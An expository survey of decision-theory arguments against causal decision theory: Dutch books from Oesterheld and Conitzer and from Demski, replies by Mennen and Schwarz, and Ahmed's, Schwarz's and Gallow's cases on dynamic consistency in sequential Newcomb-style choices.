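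The table applies all three criteria to a causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes or to chew gum. The percentages are her chances of survival.

| | Counterfactual definition | Conditional definition | Willingness-to-bind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after t0 | Consistent (one box $10,000, both $11,000) | Inconsistent (one box $990,000, both $11,000) | Inconsistent (bind $990,000, stay free $11,000) |
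| Prediction before t0 | Consistent (one box $10,000, both $11,000) | Inconsistent (one box $990,000, both $11,000) | Consistent (bind $10,000, stay free $11,000) |
| Chewing gum | Consistent (abstain 9.8%, chew 19.1%) | Inconsistent (abstain 80.2%, chew 19.1%) | Consistent (bind 9.8%, stay free 19.1%) |

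## Bets that a causal decision theorist accepts early and gives up later

A causal decision theorist who pays for the one-boxing drug expects a net gain. Two arguments try to show that the gap between her causal and conditional values can also make her lose money she could easily have kept. One is by the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, and the other is by Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both use a Dutch book, a series of offers that leads an agent to a sure loss.

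The fact that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers doesn't by itself show that causal decision theory (CDT) is wrong. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that any theory does badly if somebody rewards people for following a different one. They therefore looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist hands over money when she could have walked away without losing anything. She never does this in Newcomb's problem, because she won't pay more to play than she expects to win.

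### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if he expected her to buy nothing. They both think his prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer values money in proportion to its amount, and she has no coin or other random device whose result the seller couldn't foresee.

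If she buys a box, there is a 75% chance that he expected this and left it empty. Her expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so she would do better to buy nothing, as she does under EDT.

Under CDT, she uses her probability that each box is full, without conditioning on her own choice. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy box 1, box 2 and neither box, respectively.

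P(box 1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box must therefore have at least a 50% chance of being full, and she expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that the seller expected her to buy box 1 and 40% likely that he expected her to buy box 2. She then expects to gain $0.20 from buying box 1 and $0.80 from buying box 2, so she buys box 2. Once she has paid, she takes her purchase into account and agrees with the seller that box 2 is probably empty. The case is unstable in the same way as Death in Damascus, except that each change of mind costs her money.

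The seller could still make a profit if he were right only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in each box that he expected her to leave. Under CDT, she would expect to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of the boxes, and he would expect to gain about $0.055 from the sale.

### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer has lost money only on average, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate such averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice.

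- On Sunday, the seller makes his prediction and fills the boxes.
- On Monday, he offers to cancel the sale if she pays him $0.20.
- On Tuesday, if she hasn't paid, she may buy a box.

The seller doesn't try to predict what the buyer will do on Monday. The buyer knows all the rules in advance, but on Monday she cannot bind herself to a particular choice on Tuesday.

On Monday she has to predict what she will choose on Tuesday. She knows that if the sale goes ahead she will buy a box, though she may not know which one, and that the box will probably be empty.

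E₀[U | do(refuse to pay)] = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

E₀[U | do(pay)] = −$0.20

She pays, and so she loses 20 cents for certain when she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday. She loses money whichever theory she uses on Monday because she can expect to buy a box.

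This case differs from the one-boxing drug in the order of events. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist doesn't want to bind herself once the predictor has filled the boxes. Here, the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so nothing the buyer does on Monday can affect what is in them. A causal decision theorist would still pay up to $0.25 for a device that stopped her from buying a box, even if nobody else could detect it.

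The whole gain comes from changing her act, so her position resembles that of Ulysses, who also wants to prevent an act because of the act's own results. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a related point. In Newcomb's problem, she can defend choosing differently early and late by pointing out that she loses her influence over the opaque box in between, but she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

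### Why the counterfactual definition misses this case

We might expect the counterfactual definition to detect a conflict that has nothing to do with influencing the predictor. It doesn't. Suppose that on Monday she thinks she is equally likely to buy either box, and she is sure that the seller expected her to buy one of them. If she is going to buy box 1, that box has a 25% chance of being full. If she is going to buy box 2, box 1 has a 75% chance of being full. An intervention that makes her buy box 1 leaves its contents alone, so she averages the two:

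P₀(box 1 is full) = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5

E₀[U | do(buy box 1)] = 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The same calculation applies to box 2.

| | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, by intervention | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Monday, by conditioning | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Tuesday, by intervention | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

Ranking the acts by intervention, she prefers buying either box to buying nothing on both days, so she passes the counterfactual definition. Yet she pays on Monday to stop herself from acting on that ranking, so she fails the willingness-to-bind test. She also fails the conditional definition, because the ranking it uses puts buying nothing first on Monday.

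In Newcomb's problem, the value of a secret device matched the counterfactual ranking because the agent knew that she would otherwise take both boxes, but the buyer doesn't know which box she would choose. If a stranger secretly picked a box for her at random, she would expect to gain $0.50, because the seller could not have foreseen the pick. If she chooses for herself, she expects to lose $0.25, because the seller tried to predict her choice.

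She also could not be certain on Monday that she would buy box 1. If she were, box 2 would have at least a 75% chance of being full and would be worth $1.25 or more, so she would expect to buy box 2 instead.

### Ways to refuse the boxes

A causal decision theorist could claim that nobody can predict her well enough to run the scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

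Tossing a coin would help her if the seller could not foresee how it would land. She would have an even chance of finding $3 and would expect to gain $0.50. But CDT doesn't require her to toss it. At least one box always seems to her at least as good as the coin, and if the boxes seem equally good, she could just as well choose the one that comes first in the alphabet. The seller could also empty both boxes if he saw her toss a coin, which would give her a causal reason not to toss one.

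In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT tells her to buy a box. On his version of CDT, an option must have the highest expected utility by the probabilities she holds when she chooses, not those she held before she began to deliberate. None of her three options qualifies. If she settles on box 1, she should expect box 2 to be full, and if she settles on box 2, she should expect box 1 to be full. If she settles on buying nothing, she should expect both to be full. Schwarz concludes that she should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she expects a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday.

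If the seller can foresee this too, the buyer has no stable state to settle into. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may then be the better choice, or that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the options. He accepts that someone who expects to buy a box foolishly on Tuesday may sensibly pay 20 cents to prevent it. But he denies that CDT licenses a sure loss, because it would not have approved both steps. This answers the charge as Oesterheld and Conitzer put it, but it gives a predictable buyer little guidance on Tuesday, and they want a theory that tells such an agent what to do.

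She could also refuse because she dislikes risk. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that causal decision theorists can play safe in a closely related case if they are risk-averse. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out by assuming a risk-neutral buyer. Without that assumption, the seller could raise the prize to persuade her. If he were right 95% of the time, he could put almost $20 in a box and still expect a profit, and few people would refuse an even chance of gaining nearly $19 at the risk of losing only $1.

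Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another change to the theory that helps her more. Instead of assigning a single probability to each box being full, she might consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value in that range. If the chance that a box is full could be as low as 25%, buying it has a worst-case value of −$0.25, so she buys nothing. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever probability she uses. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their offer as a devastating counterexample to CDT in its usual form, but this variant avoids the loss and keeps two-boxing.

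### Demski's bet on one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument depends on specially arranged boxes. Demski wanted an argument that would work for any act whose causal and conditional values differ, as long as the agent gives the act a nonzero probability. He uses "CDT" to mean any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, even if the counterfactuals aren't about physical causes.

His first attempt, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, used Death in Damascus. As the traveller chooses a city, a bookie offers him a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. The traveller evaluates the bet by intervention, which gives him a 50% chance of survival, so it seems worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. As soon as he has chosen, the bookie offers him half a unit for agreeing to give up 3 units if he survives. He now expects to die in the city he has chosen, so he accepts. The payments of 3 cancel,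 and he has lost half a unit. He can foresee this loss, but the bookie will make the second offer whether or not he takes the first, so the side bet still looks like a gain when he chooses his city.

Diffractor objected that the scheme doesn't extend to the cosmic ray example. To exploit the low conditional value of the right-hand path, the bookie would have to offer a bonus large enough to make the agent go right. But if going right became her best option, taking that path would no longer be a sign that a cosmic ray had hit her, and the gap would disappear. Demski replied by reversing the order, and in his revised argument the bookie sells a very small bet before the choice and buys it back during the choice.

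Let C be the causal value of some act a, so that C = E[U | do(A = a)], and suppose that its conditional value E[U | A = a] is different. The bookie sells a contract that applies only if the agent does a. If the conditional value is higher than C, the contract pays U − C. If it is lower, the contract pays C − U. Before she chooses, the agent values the contract at:

P(A = a) × |E[U | A = a] − C|

The bookie charges less than this, so she buys. While she is choosing, he offers to buy the contract back for half the price.

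Suppose that just before choosing in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist thinks there is a 10% chance that she will take one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice she makes, the probability that the million is there is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 10.8%.

E[U | do(one-box)] = $108,000

E[U | A = one-box] = $990,000

The contract pays her whatever she finds in the opaque box minus $108,000, provided that she takes only that box. If she finds the million, she receives $892,000. If she finds nothing, she owes $108,000. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void. Beforehand, she values it at:

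0.1 × ($990,000 − $108,000) = $88,200

The bookie asks $20,000 for the contract, and she buys it. While she is choosing between the boxes, he offers to buy it back for $10,000. She now evaluates her options by intervention and ignores the $20,000 she spent.

| | Keeps the contract | Sells the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $108,000 | $118,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $109,000 | $119,000 |

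If she takes one box, the contract has a causal value of zero, since she expects to find $108,000 and the contract subtracts $108,000. If she takes both, it is void. Selling the contract is $10,000 better in either case, so she takes both boxes and sells it. She has paid $20,000 and received $10,000.

### What the bookie knows and what the agent foresees

A Dutch book is unfair if the bookie wins by knowing more than the agent. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer discusses an example from Hitchcock. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes only on Monday if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking before. Suppose that each time she wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 on heads, and on Monday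 she pays $20 for a bet that pays $30 on tails, so she loses $5 however the coin lands. But the bookie has to know that it is Monday, and Beauty doesn't. If he didn't know either, he could sell her the second bet twice after tails, and she would gain $5.

Demski's bookie has no such advantage, since he needs only the causal value, the conditional value and the probability of the act, all of which the agent also knows. He doesn't need to predict her choice, because she sells the contract back in either case. Conitzer's paper also presents a Dutch book against followers of EDT, in which the bookie likewise needs no superior information.

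An agent who knows about the second offer has another defence. If the bookie will make that offer only to someone who holds the contract, she can work out that buying it would lose her $10,000 and refuse, as a sophisticated chooser would. Oesterheld and Conitzer, citing Ahmed, describe the same difficulty for a seller who sells a box and then charges a fee to take it back. They therefore put the extra choice before the sale.

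Demski's bookie can overcome this defence by making the second offer whether or not she accepts the first, as in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. While she is choosing, he will pay her $10,000 to issue him an identical contract. If she already holds one, the two cancel out. If she doesn't, she will still accept, because she then calculates by intervention that the contract will cost her nothing. But beforehand she expects it to cost her $88,200, so refusing the first offer is worth $10,000 − $88,200 = −$78,200 to her. Buying the first contract guarantees a loss of only $10,000, so she buys it even though she foresees the whole sequence. She is then in the same position as the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday.

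### Agents who know what they will do

If the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, a contract on one-boxing is worthless to her, so the bookie can't sell it. If her probability of one-boxing is p, the contract's early value is 980,000p(1 − p).

| Probability of one-boxing | Causal value of one-boxing | Early value of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $245,000 |
| 10% | $108,000 | $88,200 |
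| 1% | $19,800 | $9,702 |
| 0.1% | $10,980 | $979 |

Demski accepts that the possible loss shrinks with the probability of the act. The traditional theory of Dutch books counts any sure loss as a failure of rationality, but he allows that small losses may matter less for agents with limited reasoning ability. He also accepts that the argument has almost no force against an agent who knows her choice. For her, the causal and conditional values need to agree only for the act she will actually perform, which follows from what Sjölander calls consistency. A causal decision theorist already accepts this.

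He replies that people are rarely certain of their own choices, and that CDT applies even to people who may not follow it. Both replies also help the conditional definition. He adds that defenders of CDT rely on the second point when they use the smoking lesion problem, because it is hard to see how a consistent follower of either theory could be in that situation.

Demski also tried to extend the argument to acts with zero probability by stipulating a conditional value where the usual ratio is undefined. The bookie would pay the agent a little to accept a contract on one-boxing that she will later consider unfavourable, then charge her to cancel it. There is no sure loss, because she takes both boxes, which voids the contract, and she keeps the payment. Demski points out only that under CDT she would rank one-boxing and paying to cancel the contract above one-boxing and keeping it, which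 he considers moderately damning.

### Acts that happen by accident

MIRI (2021) highlighted Alex Mennen's critique of a core argument for Demski's view of counterfactuals. Mennen asked where the positive probability comes from. Some learning systems occasionally try each available act at random to find out what it does. Suppose the agent takes one box 10% of the time in this way, whatever she intends. She buys the contract, then intends to take both boxes and sell it.

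If her intention succeeds, as it does in 90% of cases, she sells a void contract and is down $10,000. In the other 10%, she takes one box while still holding the contract. If the predictor foresees random acts as accurately as any others, the contract pays $882,000 on average in those cases, or $862,000 after its price. She therefore expects to gain 0.9 × (−$10,000) + 0.1 × $862,000 = $77,200, so this isn't a Dutch book.

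We could let her decide in advance whether to sell in the random cases as well. Mennen argues that she should then keep the contract. The $108,000 is the causal value of deliberately choosing one box, and she can't use it to decide what to do if her intention to take both boxes fails.

Demski concedes that this agent isn't certain to lose money. He replies that CDT, when used to judge each of her possible acts, still favours selling the contract along with each one. But Mennen objects that the causal value of an intended act is the wrong value to use for an accidental one, and a causal decision theorist can consistently agree.

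### Bets that change the choice

The argument also requires that buying the contract doesn't change what she does with the boxes. Demski notes that ordinary Dutch books make a similar assumption, even for bets on things the agent can influence, such as an election in which she votes. In the Newcomb example, though, the contract is large enough to change her choice. Suppose that after buying it she becomes 50% confident that she will take one box. One-boxing is now worth $500,000 by intervention, and the contract adds $392,000, for a total of $892,000. Taking both boxes and selling is worth only $511,000. She would take one box and keep the contract, and the bookie would have no guaranteed profit. A rise in her probability of one-boxing from 10% to a little over 11% is enough to produce this result.

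Demski suggests making the bet smaller, for example by multiplying its payoff by 0.001. The bookie then sells the contract for $20 and buys it back for $10. The contract adds at most $882 to the causal value of one-boxing, while taking both boxes is always worth an extra $1,000. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes and sells the contract back, however her confidence changes, and loses $10.

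Another difficulty is easier to see with the smaller bet. The bookie is sure to profit only if the buyer follows CDT when she chooses, but the contract is worth buying only if she thinks she may not. A causal decision theorist who trusts herself to follow CDT would refuse it. The opt-out offer is a stronger argument in this respect, because the buyer can be certain that she will follow CDT and unsure only which box she will buy. Demski's contract also avoids the difficulty in Death in Damascus, where the traveller may not know which city he will choose.

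### Whether she learns anything in between

The agent makes no observation between the two offers. When she considers taking one box, she supposes that she is taking it, which might seem to give her new information and so perhaps a good reason to change her mind about the contract. Demski replies that considering an act isn't the same as learning that one will perform it.

He adds that new information wouldn't excuse the loss. People often buy something and sensibly sell it after bad news, but if she knows she will want to sell whatever she learns, she should not have paid more for the contract than she will get back. This reply works against an agent who could foresee and avoid the loss. It is weaker when the bookie will make his second offer whether or not she buys the contract, because buying it is then her best protection against what she expects to do later.

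Deliberating could also change her probabilities. Mennen points out that if she expects to learn something relevant before she acts, the bookie must specify whether the contract uses her earlier causal value or her later one. She may no longer want to sell a contract that uses the earlier value, and she won't buy one that uses the later value, because she knows it will be worth something only if she takes an act that looks worse to her at the time. The smaller bet avoids the first difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better whatever she learns about herself, but not in cases without a dominant act. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about Ahmed's sequential bet against CDT, in which the sure loss depends on the agent keeping her initial probabilities while she deliberates.

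### Agreement without adopting EDT

Demski concludes that an agent's causal and conditional values should agree for any act she gives positive probability. In Newcomb's problem, she would then value one-boxing at $990,000 both causally and conditionally, and take one box. But he doesn't conclude that EDT is the right theory. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski 2021) argues that agents should not calculate counterfactuals from conditional expectations, even though the two should match in real situations.

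His reason is a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it gets across safely and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge while it is crossing. The troll does this under certain conditions connected with the agent's own logic. If the agent evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it knows and working out what follows, it can prove that the troll will blow up the bridge if it crosses. It then refuses to cross, whatever its initial beliefs were, although it could have crossed safely.

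Demski proposes letting the causal and conditional values differ within the hypothetical reasoning of the proof. Suppose the agent's causal and conditional values for crossing are both 10. Within the proof, the agent supposes that crossing leads to disaster, which lowers the conditional value to −10 but need not lower the causal value. An agent that chooses by causal value would still cross, so the proof that it will refuse fails. Outside the proof, the conditional value can then remain at 10, leaving no difference between the two values for a bookie to exploit. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that guarantees this agreement, and he listed the problem as open.

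## Choosing a whole plan and carrying it out step by step

The counterfactual and conditional definitions both compare single acts at t2. Much of the literature on dynamic consistency instead compares plans, which specify what the agent does at every point of choice. On this approach, an agent is inconsistent if she could rationally choose a plan but could not rationally carry it out. Newcomb's problem is a poor test of this kind of consistency because it has only one point of choice, so Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), added a second point.

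### Newcomb Insurance

In Ahmed's case, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice. After she chooses but before anyone opens the opaque box, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she stands to win $25 or lose $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she stands to win $75 or lose $25.

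| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser first works out how she will bet later. By the time she bets, she will know how many boxes she took and will be almost certain that the predictor foresaw this, so she will bet that the predictor was right. Under CDT, her choice of boxes then depends on what she thinks the predictor expected. If she is confident that it expected one-boxing, taking one box is worth $125 and taking both is worth $25. If she is confident that it expected two-boxing, taking one box is worth −$75 and taking both is worth $25.

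Whatever the predictor expected, taking one box and betting on the predictor pays $50 less than taking both and betting against it, and taking both boxes and betting on the predictor pays $50 less than taking one and betting against it. Each pair of choices that CDT allows is therefore dominated when we compare the pairs as plans. A follower of EDT also makes a dominated pair of choices, since she takes one box and bets on the predictor, but she doesn't accept dominance reasoning in cases like this.

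### Ahmed's argument and the reply from control

Ahmed uses Newcomb Insurance to challenge the dominance argument for two-boxing. He takes that argument to rest on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices. Since CDT violates the sequential version in this case, he concludes that the original principle is "completely unmotivated".

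In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that under the principle for single choices, an agent should choose the best of the things she can bring about. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma could both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought this about alone. An agent who controls only her present choice is in a similar position with respect to her later self.

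Suppose she takes one box, confident that it holds $100. She can see that taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would pay $175. But if she took both boxes now, she would still bet on the predictor later and end up with $25. Once she has taken one box, betting against the predictor would reduce her total from $125 to $75. The better plan differs from hers in both choices, so she cannot reach it by changing only one.

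Weirich (2015) gives a similar reply in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book. An agent directly controls the options in her present decision and only indirectly controls a sequence of decisions, so we should evaluate a sequence by evaluating each choice in it.

This reply blocks the inference from single choices to sequences, but it leaves something unexplained, because prisoners want different things, whereas the agent's earlier and later selves both want to maximise the same total payoff. Schwarz accepts that this is puzzling, since nothing important seems to happen between the two choices, yet CDT treats them differently when the agent makes them together than when she makes them separately.

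But he denies that she changes her mind about the bet. An agent who knows that she will take one box already expects to lose $50 if she bets against the predictor, so she wants to bet on the predictor from the start. She would prefer to take both boxes and bet against the predictor, and she still prefers that combination when the time comes to bet.

### Plans an agent could choose and plans she could carry out

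Schwarz calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally choose it in a hypothetical decision whose options are whole plans. He calls it implementable if she could rationally choose each act in the plan when the time came to perform it. Which plans are choosable depends on the version of CDT.

An option is an equilibrium if it has the highest causal expected utility when calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she were sure of choosing it. Under what Schwarz calls permissive CDT, she may choose any equilibrium. Under best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, she may choose only an equilibrium worth at least as much as any other equilibrium, when she values each on the assumption that she chooses it.

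No plan in Newcomb Insurance is an equilibrium. If the agent is sure she will take one box, she expects the opaque box to be full, so taking both and betting against the predictor looks best. If she is sure she will take both, she expects the opaque box to be empty, so taking one and betting against the predictor looks best. There is therefore no plan she can choose, so the question of whether she could carry one out does not arise.

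Schwarz changes this by letting her toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees whether she will use the coin, but not how it will land. If she uses it, the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full. If she also plans to bet against the predictor, her average payoff is:

Box full: 0.5 × $75 + 0.5 × $175 = $125

Box empty: 0.5 × $75 + 0.5 × (−$25) = $25

Overall: 0.5 × $125 + 0.5 × $25 = $75

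When the box has a 50% chance of being full, no other plan is worth more than $75, so tossing the coin and betting against the predictor is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium, so it is the only choosable plan.

If she chooses one step at a time, she has other equilibria at the first step. Suppose she decides to take one box. She can then be sure that it contains $100, and she will later bet on the predictor, for a total of $125. Taking both boxes would give her $25, and tossing the coin would give her an average of $125, so neither is better, and taking one box is an equilibrium worth $125. Tossing the coin is also an equilibrium, worth $75, as is taking both boxes, worth $25. Best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box, so she cannot carry out the only plan she could choose. Permissive CDT allows her to toss the coin and so carry out that plan.

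### Schwarz's four principles

Schwarz distinguishes four principles that might be meant by dynamic consistency. In plain words, they are:

- DC1: If the agent could rationally choose a plan, she could rationally carry it out.
- DC2: If a plan looks best at the start, each of its acts looks best when its turn comes.
- DC3: If she could choose a plan at the start, she could still choose the rest of it after carrying out the first part.
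- DC4: If a plan looks best to someone who is going to follow it, each of its acts still looks best to her when its turn comes.

To state them exactly, let the plan π consist of the acts a₁, …, aₙ. EU is causal expected utility at the start, and EUᵢ is causal expected utility after she has performed the acts before aᵢ. We also need the causal expected utility of an option x for someone who is sure that she will follow π:

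EU(x; π) = Σ P(K | π) × U(K and x)

As before, K stands for a way things might be that her choices cannot influence. Each principle applies to every plan π and every point i.

| | If, at the start | Then, after a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | π is choosable | aᵢ is choosable |
| DC2 | EU(π) ≥ EU(π′) for every plan π′ | EUᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(b) for every alternative b |
| DC3 | π is choosable | aᵢ, …, aₙ is choosable as a plan for the remaining choices |
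| DC4 | EU(π; π) ≥ EU(π′; π) for every plan π′ | EUᵢ(aᵢ; π) ≥ EUᵢ(b; π) for every alternative b |

DC2 fails under any version of CDT. An agent who is sure she will take one box in Newcomb Insurance thinks the best plan is to take both and bet against the predictor, which she expects would leave her with $175. If she took both, she would conclude that the predictor had expected this and that betting against it would leave her with −$25. The plan looked best only because she was sure she wouldn't follow it. Schwarz does not think a causal decision theorist should worry about violating DC2, and he designed DC4 to exclude such plans.

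### Valuing a plan causally, given that one will follow it

The condition in DC4 uses conditional probabilities differently from the conditional definition of dynamic consistency, though the two may look alike. The agent conditions once, on the plan she is going to follow, to estimate what the predictor expected. She then holds that estimate fixed and compares all the plans by intervention. A follower of EDT would condition separately on each plan, so her estimate would vary from plan to plan.

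Schwarz's Two Buttons case shows the difference. An agent first decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. She is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices and set her payoffs accordingly.

| Plan | Predictor expected her to press only the first | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
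| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Under EDT, pressing only the first button is best, because learning that she would do so means learning that she would get $12. The corresponding amount is $10 for pressing both and $0 for either of the other two plans. Under CDT, pressing only the first is not an equilibrium. If she were sure of doing it, she would know that the predictor had expected it, and pressing neither would then pay $15. Pressing both is the only equilibrium, since if she were sure of doing that, she would get $10 from it and nothing from any other plan.

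### Why the rest of a plan stays best

Schwarz proves that if a plan is causally best for someone who will follow it, the rest of the plan stays best for her at every later point. Suppose that π is such a plan. It is then at least as good as any other plan, including those that begin with the same acts and differ only from point i onwards:

EU(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, …, aₙ; π) ≥ EU(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ, …, bₙ; π)

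Someone who is sure to follow π is sure that she performs the acts before point i. Supposing that she later does something different leaves these earlier acts unchanged, because causal supposition does not backtrack. We can therefore drop them from both sides:

EU(aᵢ, …, aₙ; π) ≥ EU(bᵢ, …, bₙ; π)

When she reaches point i, she has performed the earlier acts and updated on them. Conditioning now on following the rest of the plan gives her the same probabilities as conditioning on the whole plan at the start. The rest of the plan is therefore an equilibrium at point i. Permissive CDT allows her to choose any equilibrium, so it satisfies DC3.

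The proof does not show that the rest of the plan remains the best equilibrium. In Two Buttons, she could not plan at the start to press only the first button, because pressing neither would have paid more. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither. If she is now sure that she will leave the second button alone, she expects $12 and would get no more by pressing it, so leaving it alone has become an equilibrium. Pressing it is also an equilibrium, but is worth only $10. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore requires her to leave it alone, although at the start it allowed only the plan of pressing both. This violates both DC3 and DC1. The coin variant violates only DC1, because if she did toss the coin, betting against the predictor would still be the right choice.

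DC4 is harder to prove because it concerns only the next act, and to evaluate that act the agent needs to know what she would do afterwards. Schwarz's proof assumes that she is always certain what her later self would choose after any act she might perform now. It also assumes that if she is certain to follow a plan, she is certain that she would continue with it if she took its next step. Under these assumptions, DC4 holds, and so does DC1 under permissive CDT.

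A simple example shows why uncertainty about later choices matters. Suppose an agent can take $6 now or go on to open one of two doors, and a predictor has put $10 behind whichever door she would open. She plans to take the $6 and has no idea which door she would open. She therefore thinks each door is equally likely to hide the money, so a plan to open a particular door is worth $5 to her, and taking the $6 is an equilibrium. But going on to the doors is worth $10, because the money is behind whichever door she would open. She could choose the plan to take the $6 but could not rationally carry it out, even under permissive CDT. Schwarz calls such cases "bizarre" and leaves open how common they are.

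### A sure loss that permissive CDT may allow

Permissive CDT does better than best-equilibrium CDT on these principles, but Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases, counts against permissive CDT. An agent may press a button, which costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 otherwise. She may then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. She trusts the predictor, so she expects to take the bet.

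If she is sure she will press the button, she expects to lose $1 and win $0.50, a net loss of $0.50. Not pressing it would apparently make the prediction wrong and cost her $1.50, so pressing is an equilibrium. Not pressing is also an equilibrium, worth $0.50. Permissive CDT seems to allow either, and if she presses the button and bets, she is certain to lose $0.50. She could have avoided the loss by doing nothing at either stage. Best-equilibrium CDT requires her not to press the button, and Schwarz counts this in its favour.

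He isn't sure that permissive CDT allows the loss. An agent who is sure that the predictor expected her to press the button might still believe it after surprising herself by not pressing. She would then think that the prediction was wrong and refuse the bet, so not pressing would cost her nothing. In that case, pressing the button is not an equilibrium after all. The same question arises whenever we reason backwards from a later choice, because we have to decide what the agent would believe after doing something irrational.

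*Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) gives a general explanation of why sequences of choices cause trouble for CDT. When an agent chooses under CDT, she ignores what her act indicates about things it doesn't affect, but once she has acted, that evidence becomes relevant to her next choice. In Newcomb Insurance, for example, she uses the number of boxes she has taken to decide which way to bet. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong, but a causal decision theorist can reply that the agent should treat a completed act as evidence, like any other fact about the past.

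### Paying $60 to swap boxes

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a loss that is harder to avoid. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. An 80% reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with and left that box empty. It has put $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that, with A following C. If the prediction was wrong, each of the other two boxes was equally likely to have been predicted. After she picks, she may pay $60 to swap her box for the next one.

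Suppose she has picked A, and let a be her probability that she will keep it.

E[U | do(keep A)] = 70a − 70

E[U | do(swap for B)] = 70a − 60

Swapping is $10 better whatever a is, so every version of CDT consistent with this kind of comparison requires her to pay. The same applies if she started with B or C. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60. She could have picked the same box at the start for free. A follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even on average.

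Gallow thinks that the usual excuse for why two-boxers end up poorer doesn't work here, because someone who never swapped would do better with the same money in the same boxes. He still advises causal decision theorists to accept the result as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Just as herders who share a pasture may ruin it though each acts reasonably, an agent who cannot bind her later self may lose money through a series of reasonable choices.

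Schwarz agrees that the loss does not show that any of her choices was irrational, but rejects the comparison. A tragedy of the commons requires people with different aims, and the agent wants the highest total payoff at both stages. He thinks that the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is infallible, an agent who has picked A faces these payoffs:

| | Predictor expected her to swap | Predictor expected her to keep A |
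|---|---|---|
| Keep A | −$100 | $0 |
| Swap for B | −$60 | $40 |

Swapping is $40 better in both cases, but people who swap find a bill to pay in their first box, and people who keep that box do not. The predictor therefore gives followers of EDT better options at the second stage. This is a good defence of swapping once the agent holds A. It does not remove the loss over the whole sequence, since she could have picked B at the start and kept it, and Schwarz accepts that followers of CDT do not have worse options at the first stage.

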